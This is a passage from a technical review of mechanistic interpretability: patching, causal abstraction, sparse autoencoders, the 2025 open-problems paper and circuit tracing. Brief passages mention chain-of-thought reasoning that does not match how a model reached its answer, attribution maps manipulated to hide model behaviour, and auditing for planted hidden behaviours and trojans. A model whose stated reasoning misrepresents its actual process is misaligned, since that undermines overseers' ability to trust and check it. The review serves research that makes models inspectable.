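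The landmark experiment put a clean activation into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer. In noising, the researcher puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the part is necessary to keep the answer.

Logic gates show why the results can differ. Let A and B be two parts that equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let an output of 1 mean the right answer.

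| Run | Output if the model computes A AND B | Output if the model computes A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no patch | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted, no patch | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with clean A (denoising) | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with corrupted A (noising) | 0 | 1 |

In the AND gate, restoring A achieves nothing because B is still 0, but corrupting A breaks the answer. A is necessary and not sufficient, and only noising detects it. In the OR gate, restoring A is enough, while corrupting it does no harm because B is still 1. A is sufficient and not necessary, and only denoising detects it. The same goes for B, so a researcher who patches one part at a time in only one direction could miss both. (Bereska and Gavves explain the two directions correctly in their text, but the caption of their diagram swaps them.)

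Backup heads, like those in the Mary and John circuit, behave roughly like OR gates. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other parts made up for about 70% of a removed part's contribution. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would lower that difference by only 0.6.

Calling a component "sufficient" also doesn't mean that it could do the task alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. Denoising the neuron restores the answer, but only because its saved value already reflects the clean words and the head's output. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words' embeddings are all necessary.

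A researcher can find out how these parts connect by using path patching to patch one connection at a time, as Wang and colleagues did for the Mary and John circuit. Suppose part A affects the output, and part B reads from A. A may work entirely through B, or it may affect the output directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching of A can give the same result in both cases. Patching just the direct connection from A to the output changes the answer only in the second case.

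*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates this search. Its algorithm starts at the output, tests each incoming connection, keeps the important ones, and repeats the test on the parts they come from. But Barez and colleagues point out that most circuit-discovery methods explain how a model produces one token, and that behaviour that develops over a long answer is still difficult to summarize.

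### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Patching can show that part of a network matters without showing what it computes. Atticus Geiger and co-authors address this in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which aims to give the field a single formal theory. They treat both the network and a proposed algorithm as causal models. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on both produce corresponding results.

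The survey uses the example of a model hypothesized to add the tens, add the ones, and keep a separate variable for whether to carry a one. To test this with an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the model on 13 + 8 = 21, which needs a carry, and on 12 + 4 = 16, which does not. The researcher then copies the activation that supposedly holds the carry from the second run into the first. Without its carry, the hypothesized algorithm gives 11 for the first sum, so the model should answer 11. This is a demanding test because 11 is the wrong answer to both sums, and a patch that copied the second answer would produce 16.

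The researcher repeats this with many pairs and reports how often the model gives the predicted answer. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, researchers studying large models aim only for approximate abstraction, and this percentage measures how close the approximation is. The score needs a baseline because an activation with no effect can still match some predictions. If half the pairs have the same carry, the algorithm predicts no change for them, so such an activation would score 50% in a model that adds correctly.

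Geiger and co-authors show that this kind of abstraction combines three operations. In the addition example, the researcher ignores the parts of the network that play no role in the hypothesis, groups several neurons into one carry variable, and treats all the activation patterns that mean "carry" as one value. The theory also covers circuit analysis and causal mediation, but it does not specify which algorithm to propose or guarantee that only one will fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which examines whether mechanistic explanations are unique, suggests stricter criteria based on causal abstraction as one possible response.

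A model might not keep the carry in any single neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS), also by Geiger and co-authors, therefore learns a rotation R of the activation space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

new h = R⁻¹(R h₁, with the chosen coordinates taken from R h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the two runs. Training adjusts R, but not the model, until the swaps change the model's answers as the algorithm predicts.

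Suppose the sum of two neurons' activations encodes the carry, and their difference encodes something else. The activations are (3, 1) in the first run and (2, −2) in the second. Swapping the second run's value into the first along the direction of the sum gives (1, −1), which has the second run's sum, 0, and the first run's difference, 2. Swapping only the first neuron would give (2, 1), whose sum, 3, and difference, 1, match neither run.

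DAS needs pairs of prompts that ideally differ only in the variable of interest. Mueller and colleagues add that a failed search does not show what was wrong with the hypothesis, and that a successful search, like a powerful probe, may have learned the variable itself rather than found it in the model.

Causal scrubbing, by Chan and co-authors, tests a hypothesis by making replacements that should *not* matter if the hypothesis is right, then checking that the model still performs well. In an interchange intervention, the researcher instead changes a variable and predicts how the answer will change. To scrub 13 + 8, a researcher could take the carry activation from 27 + 6, which also needs a carry, and replace supposedly irrelevant activations with ones from random sums. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer 21.

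Bereska and Gavves rank causal scrubbing as the most permissive of these tests and full causal abstraction as the strictest. A method that checks whether the network and the explanation match one step after each intervention falls between them. A vague hypothesis can easily pass causal scrubbing. If it treats no two activations as equivalent and none as irrelevant, it allows no replacements, so performance cannot fall.

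### The dispute over subspace patching

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda raised a more serious problem with methods like DAS in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They argued that patching a subspace can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

For example, suppose an activation has two entries, *a* and *b*. The entry *a* is −1 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, but it doesn't affect the output. The entry *b* would affect the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. Copying the whole activation from the second prompt to the first changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the output stays the same. Patching only along the diagonal direction, where *a* and *b* increase together, changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1) instead, and the output changes because *b* is no longer 0. The patch has used the difference in *a* to change *b*, which normally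 doesn't differ between the prompts.

Makelov and co-authors found a direction like this in a feedforward block of a model doing the Mary and John task. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching that direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the block's entire activation raised it by 8%.

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and co-authors argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that such effects can still be meaningful, and that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and co-authors' definition.

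The 46.7% result shows that a subspace patch can succeed without showing how the model normally works, so researchers should also report the effect of patching the whole activation. But a difference between the two effects doesn't prove an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that patching the direction Makelov and co-authors accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at the same place. This can happen because the whole activation carries other information, whose effects may partly cancel out the one under study.

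Keeping the change small does not solve the problem either. In the example above, the misleading patch moves the activation by about 1.4, which is less than the distance of 2 between the two natural activations.

### What the survey recommends

Mueller and colleagues judge a mediator by four criteria. An explanation should use few parts (sparsity), cover a wide range of inputs (generality), isolate the behaviour in question (selectivity), and match what the model does (faithfulness). These criteria conflict, so the right mediator depends on the goal. Directions, for example, tend to do better than layers on sparsity and selectivity but worse on generality. They may also be less faithful because a researcher has to learn them.

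They illustrate this with a model that answers multiple-choice questions. A developer who wants to predict when it will fail but has no theory of how it works should start with directions from an unsupervised method such as a sparse autoencoder. A researcher who wants to test whether the model represents truthfulness as a separate concept should train a probe or, if they can write pairs of prompts that differ only in truthfulness, use a more precise method like DAS. Someone who just wants to correct particular wrong answers can begin by patching whole layers or blocks and then edit the weights.

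None of these examples starts with neurons or heads, although much of the field's best-known work does, including the Mary and John circuit. Mueller and colleagues would use neurons and heads mainly for toy tasks, or when a sparse autoencoder is likely to work badly or is too expensive to train.

Mueller and co-authors present this advice as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is limited. In the classifier study by Marks and co-authors, removing autoencoder directions reduced bias more effectively than removing neurons. But another study found that directions learned from labelled examples worked much better than those from autoencoders. For editing, Peter Hase and co-authors found that the place where patching locates a fact is not always the best place to change it.

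### Why researchers have not settled on one mediator

In the 2024 version of the survey, Mueller and co-authors complained that most studies used their own evaluations and compared only methods that used the same kind of mediator. By the time the journal *Computational Linguistics* published the final version in March 2026, Mueller and other co-authors had built a benchmark that compares methods across different kinds of mediator. It measures only faithfulness and sparsity, because generality and selectivity are harder to test at scale. A method could therefore score highest on the benchmark while explaining only a narrow set of inputs.

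A researcher may also study a certain kind of part because the available software supports it. Some popular libraries make it easy to intervene on neurons, heads and layers, while another specializes in learned subspaces.

According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the competing definitions of "feature" also reflect real disagreement about the right level of analysis, because each assumes something different about what makes a unit interpretable.

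Mueller and colleagues think that better mediators almost certainly exist. They suggest looking for regions that span several layers, and for features that no single direction can capture. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) offers another candidate, in which a model multiplies a vector for an item, such as a name, by a vector for the item's role, such as its place in a sentence. It presents evidence that these combinations influence behaviour in many cases, but still calls the choice of unit a critical question and warns that an analysis will be "doomed" if it is built on the wrong units.

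## The multi-author open-problems paper on methods (January 2025)

Mueller and colleagues could not settle which units researchers should study. Sharkey and colleagues treat this question as a central unsolved problem in the field. They also ask what can go wrong when researchers describe the units they have chosen and try to check those descriptions.

### How 29 people wrote one paper

The paper has 29 authors from 18 organisations. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded it and gave feedback on drafts. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, coordinated the work. Lee Sharkey of Apollo managed the project and combined the contributors' views. Bilal Chughtai did much of the framing and editing and drew the figures. All the authors helped with first drafts or comments. According to a notice on the January version, the text is Apollo's synthesis and may not reflect the views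 of any individual author or institution.

The notice matters because some of the paper's authors had worked on studies it criticises or had disagreed with each other in print. Jeff Wu helped write the GPT-4 study behind the paper's most striking figure. Neel Nanda and Atticus Geiger were on opposite sides of the dispute over subspace patching. The paper reports Nanda's side and notes that others contest it, but does not settle the dispute.

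The preprint appeared on 27 January 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version that September. In the revision, Sharkey and colleagues added a summary diagram, a table of methods and a longer discussion of attribution, and cited newer Anthropic work on circuit tracing. They also called for research on decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations. The most significant addition is a paragraph in which they concede that it may never be possible to reverse engineer very large networks completely, because the parts may be too complex or too numerous to be of use. The conclusion now qualifies the field's ambitious goals with "if they can be achieved". Both versions contain the main criticisms of current methods.

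### Two routes into a network

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways to study a network. In reverse engineering, a researcher splits the network into parts and works out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, the researcher starts with a human concept, such as toxicity, and looks for the part of the network that corresponds to it.

The argument for reverse engineering is that networks may use concepts that nobody would think to look for. Some image models recognise elephants by skin texture more than by shape, and some identify fish by the fingers of the person holding them. Language models can also be very good at things people do badly, such as predicting the next token, which a model 1% the size of GPT-3 does better than humans.

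Modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, is an especially clear case. A person adding 7 and 8 on a 12-hour clock might get 15 and subtract 12 to reach 3. A small transformer trained on such sums learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which amounts to treating numbers as angles. On the clock, 7 is 210 degrees and 8 is 240 degrees. Together they make 450 degrees, the same position as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. Researchers understood this method only after the network had learned it, and a search for a part of the network that subtracts 12 would have failed.

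Reverse engineering has three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. If a description fails validation, the researcher must either change it or decompose the network differently. Human concepts are still hard to avoid, since a person or a language model has to put the description into words.

### Dividing the network into parts

Neurons, attention heads and whole layers have the weaknesses that Mueller and colleagues describe, and some representations also seem to span several layers.

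Researchers have therefore looked for patterns across many neurons. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. It cannot find more directions than the activation space has dimensions, which is a serious limitation if superposition is real. In the pentagon from the toy model, five features share two dimensions, so the method returns at most two directions. If the five features are equally common and independent, the activations vary equally in every direction, so the choice of two perpendicular directions is arbitrary.

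Sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, avoids this limit. Two related methods are transcoders, which predict a later activation from an earlier one, and crosscoders, which can read from and reconstruct many layers at once. Sharkey and colleagues describe the family as the most popular approach to unsupervised decomposition and spend several pages on its faults.

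### The case against sparse dictionary learning

The most direct test of a dictionary is to replace a model's real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and let the model continue. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and covered the residual stream at one layer, five sixths of the way through the model. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

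That does not mean GPT-4 lost 90% of its ability. Prediction error falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small increase in error can correspond to a large reduction in compute. Still, the figure is more informative than the measure that earlier studies used, which compares the reconstruction with an activation of all zeros:

score = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

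The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on this measure. If a model's normal loss is 2 and zeroing the layer raises it to 12, a score of 98.2% leaves the loss at 2.18, which could be a substantial drop in performance for a good language model. As Gao and colleagues point out, zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a very poor reconstruction can score highly.

Sharkey and colleagues also report that reconstructions lowered the performance of GPT-2 small by 10% with task-specific autoencoders and by 40% with autoencoders trained on general text. Both figures come from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They tested the model only on sentences like the one about Mary and John, so the figures don't describe its performance in general.

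Makelov and colleagues also made dictionaries from labels, using the two names and the order in which they appeared, to compare with those the autoencoders learned. Replacing activations with sums of these labelled features preserved the model's behaviour well, and editing the features changed it as expected. So a good dictionary for this task existed, but the autoencoders did not learn it. One reason was what the researchers call feature occlusion. When an activation contained two relevant attributes, the autoencoder tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight.

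A larger and sparser dictionary would reduce the error. Sharkey and colleagues accept that this is feasible but expensive, and note that in the limit such a dictionary assigns one latent to each data point. It would then reconstruct all the data without explaining any of it.

There may also be a limit to how much a larger dictionary can reduce the error. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results includes a term that does not shrink as the dictionary grows. With 32 active latents, this term is about 20% of the error from always guessing the average activation, and with 128 it is still about 18%. This extrapolates well beyond any dictionary they trained, but it suggests that the method cannot capture part of each activation. They say this part could be unstructured noise or have some other kind of structure.

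Joshua Engels and co-authors found that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of the size and direction of the autoencoders' error. The error is therefore not pure noise, and the autoencoders must be missing something systematic. Sharkey and colleagues see this partly as good news because a predictable error may be easier to fix. They are less hopeful about including the error as a node in a circuit. The node lets the circuit account for the full activation, but it contains everything the autoencoder failed to capture, which could include what the researcher most needs to explain.

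The next objection is that the method takes a lot of compute, since each layer needs its own large dictionary. In January 2025, nobody had publicly applied it to every activation space in a large model, so the total compute required was unknown. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. They also found ways to waste less compute on latents that stop activating altogether. Without precautions, up to 90% of latents did so, compared with only 7% in their 16-million-latent autoencoder.

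One alternative is to train models that are easier to take apart from the start, for example by making activations or weights sparse. Sharkey and colleagues want more work on this but report that many attempts reduced performance too much, and that superposition returned. Some researchers instead fine-tune an existing model to make it more interpretable, which is cheaper than training a new one.

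#### Linearity and sparsity

Sparse dictionary learning assumes that representations are linear, meaning that concepts combine by adding their vectors and a stronger instance of a concept has a longer vector. In the recurrent networks that Csordás and co-authors studied, the second condition fails because a vector's length indicates *which* item it represents. Sharkey and colleagues reply that the weaker claim, that *some* concepts are linear, still has good support. The weaker claim justifies using the method, but not assuming that a dictionary lists everything the model represents.

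The assumption about sparsity is harder to defend, because the features that make a description sparse need not be the ones the model uses. Suppose a model represents "red" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1. The standard penalty is α times the sum of the latents' values, so an autoencoder that describes a red square with one latent for each concept has a penalty of 2α. An autoencoder with a single "red square" latent, pointing halfway between the two directions, needs a value of only √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41α. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the combined latent if the dictionary has room for it. With ten colours and ten shapes, a large dictionary could end up with 100 latents for combinations instead of 20 for the underlying concepts.

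Sharkey and colleagues group this problem, known as composition, with feature absorption and feature splitting. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one latent into several narrower ones. They note that researchers disagree about whether splitting is a fault. It can be useful when the narrower latents have clear meanings, but in the Mary and John study, Makelov and colleagues found that attributes with only two values split into many latents without a clear interpretation.

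Minimum description length favours the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down. By this measure, a larger dictionary makes an explanation longer even if few of its latents are active. Picking one latent from 16 million takes about 24 bits, while picking one from 1,000 takes about 10. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that minimum description length may be a better target than sparsity, but they also say that no simple measure may be enough.

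#### Geometry, weights and missing concepts

A dictionary turns an activation into a list of latents and their strengths. The list might include "Monday" and "Tuesday" without showing that the model arranges the days in a circle. A researcher can recover the angles between the dictionary's vectors, but the method does not explain why they are arranged that way or how the model uses the arrangement. Sharkey and colleagues write that the list may be good enough if only relationships between neighbouring features matter, but that the missing geometry is a fundamental problem if every feature's position relative to every other matters.

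It is also unclear how to apply the method to a representation spread over several attention heads. Crosscoders can find features that span layers, but using those features to explain the network causally is harder. The 2025 work on circuit tracing had made some progress on this by the time of the revision.

The deepest objection is that dictionaries describe activations, not the computation that the weights perform. Suppose a dictionary for a feedforward block's input has a latent for "Eiffel Tower", and a dictionary for its output has a latent for "Paris". A researcher who sees both latents become active knows what information entered and left the block, but not how the block got from one to the other, or whether the "Paris" latent came from something else in the input. Finding out requires further experiments, which can be slow and may give results that hold only for the data used.

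Transcoders help somewhat because they learn how a block's output depends on its input. But a transcoder is a separate network that imitates the block, and it can produce similar outputs through a quite different mechanism. Better training or a larger dictionary could plausibly reduce the reconstruction error, but the result would still describe activations rather than weights. The September revision's call to decompose the weights themselves is important because it addresses this limitation.

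Finally, the dictionary may lack the concept a researcher wants. Kantamneni and co-authors did find one latent that identified grammatical sentences more accurately than their test's official labels, but more often no small set of latents matches the concept. Kissane and co-authors found that autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them. Training on more suitable text can help, but this dependence on the text is awkward for a method that was supposed to find a network's basic units. Sharkey and colleagues add that the dictionary may simply be too small, or that the model may not divide up the subject as people do, in which case the dictionary could be working properly and still be of little practical use.

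Many of these objections stem from the lack of an agreed theory of what a feature is. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is true or only a useful idea, and point out that researchers know more about how networks could store features in superposition than about how they could compute with them. Their main hope for better foundations is that theories of why networks generalize will identify the right units, but none of these theories had yet produced anything interpretability researchers could easily use. They do not think the field should wait for such a theory, since even a confused concept can lead to useful work.

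### Describing what a part does

A description of a part can cover what activates it, what it causes, or preferably both. A neuron that responds to French text might make the model write in French, or it might do little except lower the scores of English words. The same text would activate the neuron in either case.

Labelling part of a model by the inputs that activate it most can produce convincing labels for almost anything. Researchers have found plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions in activation space. Tolga Bolukbasi and co-authors showed annotators the inputs that most strongly activated particular directions in BERT, and the annotators reached very different conclusions depending on which dataset the inputs came from.

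Automatic scoring can miss such mistakes. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word *stop*" accounts for every activation, so it has perfect recall. But if only one in ten uses of "stop" follows "don't" or "can't", nine in ten of the activations it predicts will not happen, so its precision is 10%. An earlier automatic method scored this explanation highly because the method depended too much on recall. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific.

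Attribution methods have weaknesses beyond those that Ferrando and colleagues list. Most score inputs one at a time and so miss interactions between them. Someone can also train a model, or alter an input, so that the attribution map shows whatever they want. Sharkey and colleagues cite Freiesleben and König's reply that such contrived cases are too unlike real ones to undermine the maps. That reply is fair when the aim is to debug an ordinary model, but less so when someone has an interest in hiding what the model does.

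Feature visualization may help people less than natural examples do, and current versions are poor at finding trojans. For language models, the easiest option is to read the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Several studies have found that this text does not fully match how the model reached its answer, so it isn't a reliable guide either. Sharkey and colleagues suggest using a model's internals during training to reward more faithful reasoning.

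On the effects of a part, they cover the same tools as the earlier reviews, including the logit lens, patching and steering.

### Standards for validating an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues write that treating hypotheses as conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace" in the field. Their list of conflicting explanations includes a 2023 account by their coauthor Chughtai and others of how small networks learn group operations. Two later papers interpreted the same phenomenon differently.

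The basic question is whether an explanation predicts what the network will do. A minimal check is to describe the part again with a different method, and to reject the hypothesis if the two descriptions disagree. The paper lists six more kinds of test, which become roughly more demanding:

| Test | Example | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict activations, or the effect of changing them | A language model reads a neuron's description and predicts where the neuron will be active | A prediction of when a part is active does not cover its effects |
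| Predict or explain unusual failures | Hilton and co-authors explained why a reinforcement-learning agent sometimes missed its maximum reward | Ordinary testing might have found the same failures |
| Build a replacement by hand | The reconstructed curve detectors in an image model | A different mechanism could produce the same outputs |
| Recover a known answer | Conmy and co-authors ran their circuit-finding tool on a model that implements a known algorithm | Trained networks may be much messier |
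| Achieve a practical goal | Marks and co-authors helped people debug a classifier | A simpler method might do it as well |
| Achieve the goal better than competing methods | Fair comparisons on realistic tasks that researchers did not pick to suit their method | A method can win even if its explanation is partly wrong |

The last column shows why no single test is enough. The final test, for example, is the strictest measure of usefulness but does not directly test truth.

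Few studies had attempted that final test by January 2025, and those that did had not found interpretability tools consistently useful. Sharkey and colleagues worry that without such comparisons, researchers will keep developing methods that work only on simple tasks in favourable conditions. They also repeat the philosopher Maya Krishnan's more basic criticism that treating interpretability as the problem rules out other solutions too early if the real aim is fairness or safety.

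"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" allows that an interpretability method can have value before it outperforms its rivals. It may be worth using alongside a stronger method that nobody can interpret, or it may be close enough to its rivals that further progress could put it ahead. This standard is reasonable for a young method, but it could also excuse poor results indefinitely. The paper's more promising suggestion is to attempt tasks that would be hard or impossible without interpretability. For example, Schut and co-authors extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters.

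Thorough validation takes a lot of time, so Sharkey and colleagues propose sharing the work. Biologists have learned a great deal by concentrating on a few species, such as the fruit fly, and checking new results against earlier ones. The equivalent for interpretability would be an open network that takes little compute to run and is representative of other models, with public training data and several copies trained from different random seeds. No network in common use met all these criteria. GPT-2 has open weights, for instance, but OpenAI did not release its training data. Concentrating on a few small models also risks producing methods that work on those models but fail on the ones that matter for safety.

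Benchmarks could test whole methods instead of single explanations. One kind uses a program that compiles a known algorithm into a transformer's weights, so the correct explanation is known in advance. Another uses interchange interventions to train an otherwise ordinary network to follow a chosen causal structure. The second kind is probably closer to real models, though a network trained to follow a neat structure may still be easier to explain than one that learned its own.

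### What a probe can and cannot show

Probes are the standard tool for the concept-based route. They require labelled examples, and defining a concept such as toxicity precisely enough to label them can take considerable work. A probe also finds only concepts the researcher was already looking for. Methods that search for a direction separating true statements from false ones need less labelling, but somebody still has to write clear positive and negative cases. Sharkey and colleagues hope that automating dataset construction will help.

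A successful probe shows only a correlation, as the survey of BERT warned. In information-theoretic terms, an arbitrarily powerful probe measures how much information an activation contains about a concept. Processing an input cannot add information that was not already in the input and the model's weights. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore predict "Paris" from the first-layer activations for "Eiffel Tower", before the model had retrieved anything about the landmark.

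Simple probes can mislead too, because activations have so many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 training examples, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. Testing the probe on new examples exposes this error, but not a bias that runs through the whole dataset, such as toxic sentences usually being longer than harmless ones. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend test data that differs from the training data in ways relevant to the task. Here, that would mean including short toxic sentences and long harmless ones.

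They would use probes to generate hypotheses, then test these with interventions, such as erasing the concept's direction or using distributed alignment search.

A correlation can be enough for some purposes. If a monitor reliably detects toxic requests in new situations, its operator may not care whether the model uses the direction the monitor relies on. The operator would need to know whether the model uses it before editing that direction to change the model's behaviour.

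Engineers can also build concepts into a model during training. A concept bottleneck model, for example, must make its predictions through parts assigned to named concepts, so those parts are more likely to have a causal role. Like ordinary probes, this method works only for concepts that someone can list in advance.

### The circuit-discovery pipeline and its six faults

Circuit discovery combines the two routes, since a researcher chooses a human task and then takes apart the network that performs it. Sharkey and colleagues use it as a case study and divide it into five steps, much like those in Rai and colleagues' roadmap:

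1. Choose a task that the model can do and a dataset of examples.
2. Represent the network as a graph.
3. Find the nodes and connections that matter for the task, usually by patching or with gradients.
4. Propose a role for each part, design an experiment to test it, and revise the proposal until it holds up.
5. Evaluate the finished circuit.

Published papers rarely show the failed attempts in the fourth step, which makes the process look simpler than it is. The fourth step is also the least automated. The algorithm by Conmy and co-authors speeds up the third step, but a person still has to work out what the selected parts do. Sharkey and colleagues think that even a fully automated version of today's pipelines would not produce satisfactory explanations.

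The final evaluation uses the same three criteria as the roadmap: *faithfulness* (the circuit behaves like the full network), *minimality* (it has no unnecessary parts) and *completeness* (no part outside it matters for the task).

These criteria can conflict when a network has backups. Suppose either part A or part B is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit with only A is faithful but incomplete. Adding B makes it complete, but then removing either part alone changes nothing, so both appear unnecessary. Wang and colleagues dealt with this in the Mary and John circuit by also testing each head after removing some of the others.

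The first of the six faults lies in the choice of task. Researchers decide which examples belong together, but the network may not treat them as one task. Joseph Miller and co-authors found that performance varies widely within a task, so a circuit can match the model on average and do badly on individual examples. Suppose the full model favours the right answer by 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit favours it by 1 on one and by 5 on the other. Both average 3, so the circuit would get a perfect score for faithfulness despite being off by 2 on each prompt. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that researchers might use the network itself to learn how to divide behaviour into tasks.

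The graph has the weaknesses of the decomposition that defines its nodes, whether those are attention heads or autoencoder latents, and no later step can repair them. One proposal is to learn the decomposition and the circuit together.

Faithfulness has often been low as well. Tests with causal scrubbing showed that simple early accounts of induction heads, and of a model that checks whether brackets balance, left out important parts of the behaviour. Miller and co-authors also found that faithfulness scores depend on how researchers remove the rest of the network, so a score means little unless they report how they did it. For example, replacing the rest of the network with average activations can give a different result from replacing it with activations from another prompt.

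The fourth fault is that methods fast enough for large graphs, such as gradients, are approximate. Zhang and colleagues recommend confirming the highest-scoring parts by intervention, but this misses important parts that the estimate wrongly scored near zero.

Circuit-finding algorithms also struggle with backup components and with components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. An algorithm that looks for components that improve performance on a task will tend to leave out those that reduce it, even though they also affect the model's behavior.

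The sixth fault is that researchers have mostly selected tasks that are easy to define and likely to have a tidy mechanism. In the September version, Sharkey and colleagues call this "streetlight interpretability", after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Starting with easy cases is sensible, but it makes the published circuits a poor guide to how hard a typical behaviour would be to explain. Attempts to explain more arbitrary behaviours have been less successful.

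## What has happened to the listed problems since 2025

Sharkey and colleagues hoped that better methods would let researchers monitor models for unsafe reasoning, audit them before release, control their behaviour more precisely, and predict how they would act in new situations. They also hoped to train and run models more efficiently, extract knowledge that models have and people lack, and extend the methods to more kinds of model. For policy, they wanted to give companies and governments better evidence for making rules.

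Nobody has fully achieved any of these goals. Four of the underlying problems have received enough work since January 2025 to judge:

| Problem | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dividing a network into parts | Partly solved. Several methods find parts that people can understand, but none explains a whole large model. |
| Benchmarks | Partly solved for locating circuits and variables, open for judging whether an explanation is right |
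| Beating simpler methods | Open. Google DeepMind's team dropped most of its basic research on sparse autoencoders. |
| Auditing | Partly solved for hidden behaviours that researchers plant, much less tested on behaviours that arise by themselves |

### Circuit tracing

One objection to sparse autoencoders was that they describe activations but not the computation that connects them. In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, from March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and co-authors tried to describe that computation. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on an 18-layer language model. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of the feedforward blocks at that layer and every later one. They then substituted the transcoder for the feedforward blocks and called the result a replacement model.

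For a given prompt, they then hold the attention weights and normalization fixed. This makes one latent's effect on another equal to its activation times a constant, so they can draw the whole computation as a graph. They also add error nodes for what the transcoder missed.

In a companion paper, Jack Lindsey and co-authors applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph ran from "Dallas" through latents for Texas to latents for saying "Austin". With invented numbers, an "Austin" latent might receive 2.4 from "Texas", 1.0 from a latent for naming a capital and 0.4 from an error node. The graph would then account for 3.4 of the total 3.8, or 89%. To check that the original model took the same route, they replaced the Texas latents' contribution in that model with the contribution of California latents, and the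 model answered "Sacramento".

The method works less well in general than on this example. Without error nodes, the largest replacement model for the 18-layer network predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Lindsey and co-authors reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers only one prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

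Other researchers could at least build on it. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Kamath and colleagues began to fill the largest gap by explaining where attention heads attend.

### Decomposing the weights, or training them to be sparse

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and co-authors introduced a first version in January 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey followed in June with a more stable one, stochastic parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

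W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ

A small extra network estimates each piece's importance on a given input as a number g_c between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g_c and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A piece with an importance of 1 therefore always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be set anywhere from fully off to fully on without changing the output. A penalty pushes the importances down so that each input needs as few pieces as possible.

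These pieces have to add up to the original weights, whereas a transcoder only imitates the model. On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, the January version found one component for each feature. The difficulty is scaling the method to larger models. The 2025 papers mostly used toy models for which the researchers already knew the correct decomposition. In November, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs extended the June version to transformers. They found pieces of GPT-2 small that corresponded to concepts such as golf and basketball, but were still far from decomposing the whole model.

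OpenAI tried to make models easier to interpret by changing how it trained them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and co-authors trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its error below a target. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar prediction error.

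One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first feedforward block turned the opening mark into two signals, one indicating that it was a quotation mark and the other whether it was single or double. A later attention head used the first signal to find the mark and copied the second to the end of the string. Few published circuits are as complete as this one. The behaviour survived when only the circuit was kept and disappeared when the circuit was deleted.

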